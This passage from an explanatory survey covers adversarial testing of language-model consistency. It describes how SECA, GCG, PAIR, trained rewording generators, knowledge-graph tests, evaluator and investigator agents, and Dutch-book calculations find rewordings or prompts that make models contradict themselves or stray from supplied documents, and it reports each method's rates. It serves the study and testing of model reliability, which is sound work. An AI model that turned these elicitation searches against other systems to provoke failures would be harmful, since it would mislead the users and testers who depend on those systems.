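Random sampling can produce the errors in the middle column even though the models supposedly knew the answers. Liang and colleagues sampled the answers at temperature 1.0, so each model chose options in proportion to their probability. A model that gives the correct option a 98% probability will choose a wrong one about once in 50 attempts. Over 30 attempts, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

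The original wording also needs 30 attempts, because otherwise the comparison would attribute to the search errors that come from asking repeatedly. Llama-3-8B made at least one error on more than three-fifths of the questions without any rewording, and the wordings found by search raised that rate by 18 percentage points, to 81%. The increase was 32 points for Llama-3-3B and 27 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

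A search can also do far worse than the control, which simply repeats the original question. Liang and colleagues compared SECA with GCG, an older method that uses the model's internal gradients to choose strings of characters to add to a prompt. GCG succeeded on only 0.57% of questions with Qwen-2.5-7B and 6.26% with Llama-3-3B. The gibberish it added at the start made the target answer less likely, and 300 steps of optimisation did not make up for this. A tester who used only GCG might have concluded that these models were very stable.

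A success within 30 answers does not mean the model usually gets the new wording wrong. Liang and colleagues also published success rates for a single answer, which better indicate how often it does. The table below gives a simple average of their rates across the 16 subjects. It uses the full set of questions, so the figures differ slightly from those above. The GPT-4 results cover only the first 30% of the questions.

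| Model | Original, 1 answer | Original, 30 answers | Search, 1 answer | Search, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4% | 47% | 23% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 56% | 29% | 83% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | under 1% | 1% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | under 1% | 5% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 6% | 29% | 34% |

For Llama-3-3B, the search found a wording that produced at least one error in thirty answers on 81% of questions, but the average chance of an error in any one answer was only 23%. On most questions, then, the model still usually answered the new wording correctly, though it made occasional mistakes more often. For GPT-4, the corresponding rates were 34% and 29%, so where the search succeeded, the new wording produced an error about 85% of the time. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a contradiction, in which a model gives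 one stable answer to one wording and a different stable answer to another.

### Questions about a supplied text

All the models in SECA answered from what they had learned in training, but many real systems give the model a document to answer from. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) searched for rewordings that make a model depart from the document it was given.

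If q is the original question, c the document and H a score for how unfaithful an answer is to the document, they look for the rewording q′ that maximises

the expected value of H(q′, c, y), where y is the model's answer to q′ given c

The questions q and q′ must imply each other, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The document stays the same, so a failure cannot come from retrieving the wrong text.

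The probabilities of commercial models are often unavailable, so Sharma and colleagues adapted SECA to use only the models' answers. A language model graded each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicted the document or invented details, and the search kept the rewordings with the worst grades. They also adapted PAIR, in which an attacking model writes a question, receives the grade and tries again. Both methods were built for other purposes, and PAIR's was to get models to produce harmful content.

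The table gives the share of questions that a model first answered faithfully but then unfaithfully after an accepted rewording. Each cell lists PAIR's result first and SECA's second.

| Model | Financial filings | General reference texts | Deliberately false texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24% / 16% | 16% / 14% | 35% / 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20% / 25% | 18% / 22% | 50% / 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% / 25% | 22% / 24% | 42% / 70% |
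| GPT-5-chat | 21% / 16% | 24% / 10% | 46% / 57% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 12% / 51% | 18% / 40% | 42% / 57% |

The highest rates are in the last column, where the documents contain false statements and a model has to report them instead of what it learned in training. Rates also depend heavily on the search method. For MiniMax M2.1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, PAIR found failures on 12% of the questions about financial filings and SECA on 51%. For GPT-5-chat on general reference texts, PAIR found more failures than SECA, 24% against 10%. Each figure is a lower bound, and running both searches would give a higher one unless one search found all the failures that the other did.

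The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues report using 100 examples, but every accuracy they give for these five models is a multiple of 2%, as you would expect with 50 examples. They always took the model's most probable next word, which removes most random variation but not necessarily all of it. Unlike Liang and colleagues, they did not ask the original question repeatedly, so we can't tell how many failures would have happened without a rewording.

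Not all the failures are contradictions either. In about 23% of them, the model declined to answer or said the text didn't contain enough information. GPT-5-nano listed five subsidiaries of a bank when told to list them all, but only three when asked what they were. A shorter list contradicts a longer one only if both claim to be complete. Invalid reasoning was more common than declining to answer, at 36% of PAIR's failures and 29% of SECA's, and seems more likely to produce contradictions.

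Some accepted rewordings also changed the question's meaning. One replaced the "initial suspected cause" of a 2017 earthquake in South Korea with the "leading theory". The document described how the first suspicion gave way to competing explanations, so the two versions could well have different answers. MiniMax M2.1 replied that it was unable to answer the reworded version, which is defensible.

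In another experiment, the equivalence judge rejected most of the search's apparent successes. Sharma and colleagues ran a version of GCG that replaced words in the question itself and used a similarity score to keep the new question close to the original. With a loose similarity limit, the search appeared to succeed on every question with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The judge then rejected 93% of those successes as different questions, leaving a success rate of about 7%. A strict limit produced fewer apparent successes (80%) but a higher final rate (20%).

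### Training a generator of difficult rewordings

SECA runs a new search for each question. Its developers estimate that 100 questions take 8 to 16 hours on a GPU. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves most of this computation into training. It trains a small language model to write rewordings that cause errors, so that the model can later produce them for new questions without a search.

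The generator and the model it was trained to mislead both began as Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. Training used about 7,000 factual questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly. For each question, the generator wrote a group of rewordings, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones in the group.

In the first stage of training, a rewording earned one point if DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, judged that it preserved the meaning, plus up to one point for differing from the others in its group. A rewording that changed the meaning scored zero. The second stage added points for misleading Qwen2.5-3B:

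- If the model's answer was still correct, the rewording scored zero.
- If the answer was partly right, for example too general, the rewording earned one extra point.
- If the answer was wrong, it earned two extra points.

The first stage was necessary because an untrained generator often changed the question, so it would have scored zero too often to learn anything from the second stage.

Yu and colleagues then tested eight models with the generator. For questions a model had answered correctly, they report how often one rewording produced a wrong answer and how often at least one of five did. A rewording counted only if DeepSeek-V3 accepted it as equivalent.

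| Model | Simple factual questions, 1 rewording | Simple factual questions, worst of 5 | TruthfulQA, 1 rewording | TruthfulQA, worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40% | 87% | 48% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 71% | 55% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 51% | 42% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 50% | 42% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 26% | 6% | 15% |

GPT-5 was much more stable than the others, but five rewordings still produced at least one error on about a quarter of the simple questions it had answered correctly. If each rewording had independently had a 10% chance of causing an error, that share would have been about 41%, so its errors seem to cluster on particular questions, as GPT-4.1's did on school mathematics.

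The generator that produced the questions for GPT-5 was trained using Qwen2.5-3B's mistakes and never used GPT-5's answers to choose its next question. In the terms of the first section, the 10% is therefore a violation rate on a source of unusually difficult rewordings, not the result of a search against GPT-5. A search that adapted to GPT-5 might find many more errors.

It is also unclear how much the second stage contributed. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA with rewordings from different generators. The last column divides the failure rate by the share of rewordings that DeepSeek-V3 accepted, which gives a rough estimate of how damaging an acceptable rewording was. (It is rough because the acceptance rates cover all the questions and the failure rates only those that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly.)

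| Generator | Accepted as equivalent | Accepted and answered wrongly | Failures per accepted rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 65% | 30% | 47% |
| The same after the first stage | 80% | 39% | 48% |
| The same after both stages | 87% | 46% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 93% | 42% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 98% | 51% | 52% |

Training the generator raised the failure rate from 30% to 46%, mostly because more of its rewordings were acceptable. Its acceptable rewordings were only slightly more damaging than acceptable ones from the untrained version. DeepSeek-V3 did just as well with no special training for the task, only an instruction to write confusing rewordings. For a small model that gets only 41% of these questions right before rewording, about half of all acceptable rewordings seem to be damaging, whichever generator writes them.

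Liang and colleagues found that SECA's successful rewordings were longer than the original questions and had a more varied vocabulary. But they had instructed its proposer to be "expressive" and "sophisticated", so the harmless rewordings may have been longer and more varied too. Yu and colleagues made the more useful comparison, between rewordings that caused errors and rewordings that did not, and found that the two groups were very similar in length and grammatical complexity. A tester therefore could not identify the harmful rewordings by looking for long or convoluted sentences.

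### Whether damaging wordings transfer between models

If damaging wordings transferred between models, a tester could search for them on a cheap model and use them to test an expensive one. The generator trained on Qwen2.5-3B caused errors in every other model that Yu and colleagues tested, but untrained generators also caused errors in other models. Transfer should therefore be measured by how much training against one model increased the errors in another.

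On TruthfulQA, failures per accepted rewording rose from about 51% to 55% for Qwen2.5-3B itself, from 47% to 52% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 53% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B. With 250 to 320 questions per model, the first two increases could easily be due to chance, and the third is barely large enough to be convincing. If the Llama increase is real, the generator learned something that applies beyond the Qwen family.

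Whether a particular wording transfers from one model to another is a separate question. Cao and colleagues found very little such transfer, but they ranked ordinary rewordings by response quality and did not search for errors. A direct test would take the exact wordings that a search had found against one model and try them on another, with ordinary rewordings of the same questions for comparison. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues reported such a test; both groups ran a separate search against each model.

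None of the four papers tested the leading models of autumn 2026 from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or any Claude model. The strongest models that Yu and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, and they tested these only on rewordings from a generator trained on a much weaker model. Sharma and colleagues searched directly against three members of the GPT-5 family but left larger reasoning models to future work. The original form of SECA would need changes for models that reason before answering, because it depends on the probability that the answer begins with a particular letter. The version that uses only answers does not have this problem.

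### Training on the wordings that cause errors

Yu and colleagues also tested whether training on difficult rewordings could make a model more consistent. They used their generator to reword questions from the training part of SimpleQuestions, the set of simple factual questions above. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, on the rewordings paired with the correct answers.

To evaluate it, they wrote eight rewordings of each test question and kept those that preserved the meaning. They recorded how often the model answered all of them correctly and how often it answered at least one correctly. As with Reliable@k and Access@k, the difference between the two is the share of questions that the model answered correctly for some rewordings but not others.

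| Test questions and source of rewordings | All correct, before → after | At least one correct, before → after | Mixed answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, trained generator | 6% → 17% | 38% → 35% | 32% → 19% |
| SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 | 6% → 18% | 42% → 36% | 36% → 18% |
| PopQA, trained generator | 4% → 8% | 24% → 23% | 21% → 15% |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 6% → 11% | 26% → 24% | 20% → 14% |

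The fine-tuned model contradicted itself less often in all four tests. The improvement carried over to PopQA, a different set of factual questions, and to rewordings by DeepSeek-V3, so the model had learned more than the generator's style. The number of questions it answered correctly in at least one wording fell slightly, which suggests that the gain came from giving the same answer more often rather than from learning new facts.

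This is encouraging, but it does not show that difficult rewordings are better training material than ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original Qwen3-8B, not with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary rewordings or on the unchanged questions. They also tested it on rewordings chosen without using its answers. A new search against the fine-tuned model could find damaging wordings unlike any in its training data, so its worst case may have improved much less than these averages, or not at all.

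## Searching over related questions with tests written by models

A model could give the same answer to every wording of a question and still contradict that answer when asked about its consequences. For example, it might say that Ravel composed *Boléro* and that Ravel was born in France, but deny that the composer of *Boléro* was born in France. These three questions all differ in meaning, so a search like SECA, which changes only the wording, would not find the conflict.

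Related questions, such as negations, consequences and the component facts of a compound claim, form a much larger search space than rewordings. The example sentence in the first section had about a million versions, but a pair of such sentences has about a trillion. The tester also has to choose which statements to combine. A thousand statements make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Rewordings are the special case in which each question implies the other. Adding other related questions to a permitted set of rewordings therefore makes the worst case at least as large as it was for rewordings alone.

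Most of these combinations are useless because their statements are unrelated. For the rest, the tester needs a good reason to think the logical link holds. Some links depend only on words like "not" and "and", but many also depend on facts about the world. For example, "Rosa lives in Paris" implies "Rosa lives in France" only if "Paris" means the French city. Salla and colleagues used a logic solver, but a language model first had to translate the answers into formulas, and a translation mistake could create a conflict or hide one.

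One-way implications also give a model fewer ways to contradict itself. With two wordings of one yes-or-no question, two of the four possible combinations of answers are contradictory. If A implies B but not the reverse, the only contradictory combination is "yes" to A and "no" to B. Testers who read the model's answers before writing more questions can therefore concentrate on the consequences of claims it has already accepted.

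### Writing tests before or after seeing the answers

A language model can write thousands of related questions quickly. If it writes them all before the tested model answers any, the result is a larger fixed test set, like the one Paleka and colleagues produced with GPT-4o. If the question-writing model uses the answers to choose the next question, the procedure is a search.

Some tests fall between fixed test sets and adversarial search. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model writes something that uses a concept and then evaluates that use. The second question depends on the first answer, but the method doesn't search for tests that produce disagreement. The score is the share of tests on which the two uses of the concept agree, so it is an average.

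Adaptive test writing can also be used to measure ability rather than to find the worst case. *SecProbe* (2026) measures how well coding agents handle security vulnerabilities, and it writes new tasks where the results so far leave the most uncertainty about the agents' ability. It reached its target precision after 244 tasks, compared with 328 for randomly generated tasks and 346 for tasks written all at once. Adapting to earlier results therefore reduced the number of tasks needed by more than a quarter, but the tasks did not look for contradictions.

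### Choosing the contradiction first

*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) describes an early search for contradictions that worked backwards from a target answer to an input that might produce it. The search tested a small neural network, trained on about 570,000 examples, that judged whether a premise entailed a hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither, and then explained its judgement.

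For the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the network correctly chose entailment and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." With the same premise and the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it chose contradiction and explained, "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search found the second hypothesis as follows:

1. Before the search, the researchers trained a second network to work in reverse, taking a premise and an explanation and producing a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
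2. For each explanation from the tested network, a program wrote a list of conflicting statements. It either removed a "not" or moved the explanation's key phrases into a template for a different judgement, for example changing "X implies Y" to "not all X are Y".
3. The reverse network turned each conflicting statement into a new hypothesis.
4. The tested network judged the new hypothesis and explained its judgement.
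5. If the new explanation exactly matched a statement on the list, the search counted a contradiction.

This is a search in the sense used here, because the tested network's first explanation determines what to ask next. However, it has only one round, in which it tries the conflicting statements on its list without using attempts that almost succeed to improve the next ones.

Camburu and colleagues started from 9,824 test examples and found 1,044 successful hypotheses. Many of these produced the same pair of explanations, and removing duplicates left 540 pairs. The researchers read a random 100 of the pairs and judged that 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." Applying the 82% to all 540 pairs gives about 443, or 4.51% of the number of starting examples. Because the sample was only 100 pairs,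 the true figure could plausibly be from about 4.0% to 4.9%.

The 4.51% is the number of distinct contradictions the search found divided by the number of starting examples, not how often the network contradicts itself. The exact-match requirement makes it an underestimate, because a conflicting explanation with one different word would not count. But some of the conflicts may not be real. For example, the templates turn "Dog is a type of animal" into "dog is not the same as animal", and both statements are true. Camburu and colleagues report a human check of whether the hypotheses were realistic, but not of whether the explanations really conflicted.

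They also looked for contradictions by hand. They found none in the explanations for the first 50 test examples. Those examples covered different subjects, so they next chose three subjects on which the search had succeeded. They read 20 of the 1,150 explanations that mentioned a woman, all 16 about snowboarding and the only one about a prisoner, and again found no contradictions. Finally, they tried a few hand-written hypotheses that other researchers had used to confuse similar models. The network handled these well, explaining in one case that not all birds are swans and in another that a swan is a bird.

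The search therefore found contradictions that a modest amount of reading missed. The scans do not give a rate comparable to the 4.51%, because they covered few explanations and could only reveal conflicts among explanations the network had already produced. Camburu and colleagues say the scans are not a proper baseline.

### Maximising the violation of a logical rule

Camburu and colleagues' search either matches a statement on its list or fails. A year earlier, *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) introduced a search with a continuous score, which can improve gradually. Minervini and Riedel tested three networks on the same kind of sentence pairs and wrote five rules that correct judgements must follow. For example, if sentence A contradicts sentence B, B must contradict A.

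They scored the violation of a rule by comparing the network's probabilities:

size of violation = max(0, probability of the "if" part − probability of the "then" part)

If a network gives a 95% probability that A contradicts B but only 10% that B contradicts A, the inconsistency score is 0.85. When the "if" part of a rule contains two conditions, its probability is the lower of their two probabilities. A program can calculate this score for sentences that nobody has labelled.

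The search starts with ordinary sentences and makes small edits to raise the score as far as possible. It can change a word, delete a phrase or insert a phrase from another sentence. A separate language model estimates how natural each sentence is, so that the search can reject gibberish.

In one example, the first sentence was about a boy drinking from a water fountain, and the second and third both read "A male is getting a drink of water." The search changed "male" to "man" in the third, and the violation rose from 0.00 to 0.94. The network now predicted that the first sentence entailed the second and the second entailed the third, but not that the first entailed the third. Its only mistake was predicting that the second entailed the third, since a male may be a boy.

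Minervini and Riedel published examples like this one but no success rate for the search. They did measure how often the three networks broke four of the rules on ordinary sentences from the training data:

| Rule | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence entails itself | 23.76% | 0.09% | 1.00% |
| If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A | 46.17% | 16.70% | 9.84% |
| If A entails B, then B does not contradict A | 12.29% | 5.92% | 3.23% |
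| If A neither entails nor contradicts B, then B does not contradict A | 18.91% | 16.32% | 10.08% |

These rates are high enough that researchers could find a violation without a search. They also depend on how the researchers state a rule. Together, the last two rules are logically equivalent to the second, because a network that does not choose contradiction must choose one of the other two labels. The percentages differ because each rule applies to a different set of the network's judgements.

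Minervini and Riedel also ranked existing test pairs by the size of the violation and kept the worst. This is a search over a finite list, and it let them test whether one network's worst pairs were difficult for the others. The table gives each network's accuracy on the 100 worst pairs for each network, with every pair in both orders:

| Network tested | cBiLSTM's worst pairs | DAM's worst pairs | ESIM's worst pairs |
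|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 52% | 56% | 48% |
| DAM | 82% | 47% | 56% |
| ESIM | 87% | 72% | 52% |

cBiLSTM was the least accurate of the three on the ordinary test set. The other two coped fairly well with its worst pairs, whereas it did badly on theirs. A search on a weak, cheap model might therefore miss many of the questions that trouble a stronger one, although three old networks are thin evidence about modern systems.

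Training DAM on examples that the search found raised its accuracy on its own worst pairs from 47% to 83%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at about 86%. But these pairs were the worst for the original network, so the gain, like that of Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned model, may not hold against a new search.

### Following the links in a knowledge graph

Both of these searches rely on general logical rules. For factual questions, a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the relations between them (such as which region contains a town), can provide the links between questions. Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models*, used the knowledge graph Wikidata to build KonTest, a set of yes-or-no questions about places and music.

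In KonTest, a program writes the questions. It follows a chain of relations, such as a song being on an album and the album being in a band's catalogue, and uses templates to ask about every pair of items on the chain in two wordings. It then checks whether the two wordings get the same answer, and whether a model that accepts both steps of a chain also accepts the conclusion. The tested model's answers don't affect which questions come next, so KonTest is a fixed test set and doesn't optimise anything. It does target contradiction, since a model can fail the checks whether or not its individual answers match Wikidata.

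Rajan and colleagues tested four models from 2023: GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 and Falcon. They found violations in 1,917 of 9,979 valid tests, or 19.2%. The rate was 21.0% for tests that compared answers to the same question and 8.9% for tests of chains. The lower rate for chains does not show that the models reasoned well about them, because a model can break the chain rule only by saying "yes" to both steps, and the models often failed to recognise true relations. Every question was about a relation that existed, so a model that always answered "yes" would have had no violations, and Falcon tended to answer "yes" whatever the question.

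When the two wordings came up in separate conversations, the answers were inconsistent 24.2% of the time, compared with 14.0% when one followed the other in the same conversation. Having the first answer in the conversation presumably made most models more likely to repeat it. GPT-3.5, however, was inconsistent more often within a conversation, especially about places.

A link can be unsound even if it comes from a knowledge graph. In one of the published violations, GPT-3.5 agreed that Kinawley is in Ulster and that Ulster is in Ireland but denied that Kinawley is in Ireland. Ulster has three counties in the Republic of Ireland and six in Northern Ireland, and the village of Kinawley is in Northern Ireland. If "Ireland" means the country, as it did in the researchers' starting list of countries, Ulster is only partly in Ireland and GPT-3.5's last answer is defensible.

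Using a language model to check the links can be much worse. When Rajan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 look for contradictions along the chains, it found 73 real ones and reported another 128 that did not exist, so 63.7% of its reports were false. GPT-3.5 did better at writing questions. When given the relations from the graph, it wrote questions that exposed violations in 17.5% of tests, compared with 16.8% for the templates. Having a model write the questions made little difference here, but it wrote them without first seeing the tested models' answers.

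Of 1,330 distinct errors, 65.7% occurred in only one of the four models and 1.1% in all four. A list of questions that one model fails on may therefore be a poor guide to another model's failures, as Cao and colleagues found with rewordings.

### Agents that read the answers and write the next test

More recent systems give the job of writing questions to a language model that can study the tested model's mistakes. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, call this model an evaluator agent. It works in a loop:

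1. The tested model answers a fixed test set, writing out its reasoning.
2. The evaluator agent reads a selection of correct and incorrect answers and writes a hypothesis about the model's weaknesses.
3. It writes a new question to test the hypothesis.
4. A judge, which is another language model, checks that the question is valid, difficult and suitable for the subject.
5. A program rejects the question if it is too similar to earlier ones.
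6. The tested model answers the question, and the evaluator agent uses the result to revise its hypothesis.

The similarity check stops the search from repeatedly testing the same weakness, which would make the model look worse than it is. The judge rejected 40% to 70% of the proposed questions, depending on the subject, and the similarity check rejected another 20% to 50%.

Brown and colleagues found that the agent wrote significantly harder questions about contracts when it knew which examples the tested model had got wrong than when it saw random examples without that information. The model's written reasoning helped further, and so did more examples, up to about 16 to 32. This suggests that the advantage comes partly from the feedback, not just from having a language model write the questions.

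The search usually targets failures in general rather than contradictions. Of the six subjects that Brown and colleagues studied, the legal, factual and politeness tests check for wrong answers, two others check for harmful responses and bullying messages, and only the forecasting tests check for contradictions. In the forecasting tests, the agent writes sets of related questions about future events and is scored on how far the model's probabilities break the rules of probability. Other systems learn to bet against those probabilities, and the money they make is a direct measure of the same violations.

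In an example run against Llama-3.1 70B, the share of forecasting questions about sport, politics and economics fell as the search went on, while the share about technology and AI stayed high. In the final version of the paper, Brown and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet associated progress in quantum computing too strongly with artificial general intelligence. A pattern like this is more useful than a single bad pair of answers because it suggests where else to look. But an exaggerated association is a contradiction only if it conflicts with other probabilities the model gives.

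The checks were weakest for the forecasting questions. Brown and colleagues had 20 people review 20 factual questions, and the majority agreed with the judge on every question, although reviewers agreed with each other only 71% of the time. They report no human review of the forecasting questions, where the same two models, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1, served as both evaluator agents and judges. A model that gets the relationship between two events wrong when writing a question may well make the same mistake when checking one.

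In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to write prompts that produce a stated behaviour. Most of the computation happens during training, as with Yu and colleagues' generator of difficult rewordings.

They trained the investigator to imitate the probability distribution over prompts, given that the target behaviour has occurred. By Bayes' rule,

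Pr(prompt given behaviour) is proportional to Pr(prompt) × Pr(behaviour given prompt)

The investigator should therefore favour prompts that are plausible in themselves and likely to produce the behaviour. Camburu and colleagues' reverse network similarly started with the desired output and produced an input that might lead to it.

Li and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 85%, which measures how well the investigator can get a model to make false claims. It doesn't measure how often the model contradicts itself, because a model could make the same false claim every time without contradicting itself. To test consistency with this method, a tester would first ask a plain question and then set the opposite of the model's answer as the target behaviour. The tester would also have to check that the investigator's prompt didn't simply tell the model to give that opposite answer, or ask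 it to play a character who would.

Three of the papers from 2026 together contain most of the parts of an adaptive search for contradictions across separate conversations. *SecProbe* chooses its tasks adaptively, while *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* and the case files test for contradictions. The solver that checks the case files can also identify a small group of answers that cannot all be true. A tester could give these answers to an evaluator agent, which could then start a new conversation and ask about the facts involved.

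## Betting against a model's probabilities to find its largest incoherence

We can rarely be certain that a search over questions has found the worst contradiction. But once a model has given probabilities for a fixed list of events, a computer can work out the worst contradiction among them exactly, by treating the probabilities as prices and looking for bets that make money whatever happens.

Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. A bettor can treat these as prices and sell the model two tickets, each of which pays 1 if its event happens, for a total of 1.10. The two bets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor pays back 1 and keeps 0.10 whether or not it rains.

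In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, exists if and only if a set of probabilities breaks the laws of probability. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives a version in which a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. Such probabilities are called coherent. A tester can therefore look for a Dutch book instead of checking separate rules for negation, "and" and "or". This single test covers all of those rules and any others that nobody has thought to write down.

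### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are. Their calculation needs four ingredients:

- E₁, …, Eₙ are the events in the questions, and pᵢ is the probability that the model states for Eᵢ.
- ω₁, …, ωₘ are the atoms, the most detailed outcomes that the events can distinguish. Exactly one atom occurs.
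- Mᵢⱼ is 1 if Eᵢ happens in atom ωⱼ, and 0 if it does not.
- bᵢ is the stake on Eᵢ, meaning the number of tickets the bettor buys. It is negative if the bettor sells.

A ticket on Eᵢ costs pᵢ and pays Mᵢⱼ, so if atom ωⱼ occurs, the bets together earn the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. The bettor wants this to be as high as possible in the least favourable atom:

ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

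ℓ(p) is the arbitrage profit. The condition on the right caps the total stake at one ticket, counting both purchases and sales. Without a cap, the bettor could double every bet and double the profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which sets no cap, treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test for this reason. With the cap, the bettor in the rain example can sell only half of each ticket and makes 0.05.

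This is a linear program that maximises a quantity t, subject to the bets earning at least t in every atom. Standard software can solve it exactly, whereas a search over wordings can get stuck before reaching the worst case.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model forecast z, a stock's next-day return divided by the standard deviation of the stock's previous 60 daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would be between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. It gave 0.8167 for the range from −1 to 1, although the first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833.

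The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722, which guarantees a profit of 0.0111. If z falls between −1 and 1, one of the narrow tickets pays a third, which covers the third the bettor owes on the wide one. If z falls anywhere else, none of the tickets pays.

### Profit as distance from a coherent forecast

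The same 0.0111 is the smallest change that would make the forecast coherent. Raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide range by the same amount would bring both the narrow ranges' total and the wide range's probability to about 0.8056. No smaller change would work, because the gap is 0.0334 and three changes of size d can close at most 3d.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that profit and distance are always equal. Let π be a probability distribution over the atoms, and let (Mπ)ᵢ be the probability of Eᵢ under π.

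1. The bettor's lowest profit in any atom equals the lowest average profit under any π, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest part. So ℓ(p) is the maximum over b of the minimum over π of Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ).
2. This sum is linear in b and linear in π, and each ranges over a closed, bounded and convex set. Under these conditions the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places.
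3. Once π is fixed, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between (Mπ)ᵢ and pᵢ. The profit is then that gap.

This gives

ℓ(p) = min over π of [ max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| ]

A profit of 0.05 therefore means that every coherent forecast differs from the model's by at least five percentage points on some event, and that at least one differs by no more than five points on any event.

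The equality depends on whether the bets share a single cap. If each bet in the stock example had its own cap of one ticket, the bettor would make 0.0334. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) credits De Bona and Finger with proving that a cap on each bet makes the profit equal the total of the changes needed, not the largest one. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) uses a third scale, the share of starting wealth that a series of bets over time is certain to take. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation give a profit of 0.05 on Andrews and Sarkar's scale but 0.01 on the scale that Paleka and colleagues used. Readers therefore need to check the stakes before comparing profits from different papers.

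### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date between August and December 2025. They gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name, and divided possible returns into four ranges with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, and the researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation.

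The 14 questions are a fixed test set. The linear program searches over bets without needing further answers from the model. For each stock-day, it finds the exact worst case over the 14 events, and the published figures are averages of these worst cases.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had the lowest average profit of the 15 models, at 0.002067, or about 0.2 percentage points. The others included much newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average profit, at 0.1994. On an average stock-day, every coherent forecast differed from Mistral's by about 20 percentage points or more on at least one event.

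Even GPT-OSS-120B was sometimes clearly incoherent. Betting against it yielded a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The models gave probabilities to four decimal places, so rounding alone could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between average profit and Brier score was 0.91, although Brier scores varied much less than profits did, from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Some of the newer models may have learned the outcomes in training, which would improve their accuracy scores. The profit calculation doesn't use outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also ask GPT-OSS-120B about days two, five and ten years after the original dates without waiting for the results. They measured average profits of 0.0070 to 0.0080.

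Geometry explains a small part of the link between coherence and accuracy. As Paleka and colleagues noted, a forecaster can improve incoherent probabilities without knowing what will happen. In the rain example, changing 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% lowers the sum of squared errors by 0.005 whether or not it rains. A similar correction would lower Mistral Small 3.2's average Brier score by at least 0.1994²/14, or about 0.003, whatever the outcomes. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.019, so most of the correlation must have another cause, probably that stronger models are both more coherent and more accurate.

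### Linked events, grouped questions and irrelevant remarks

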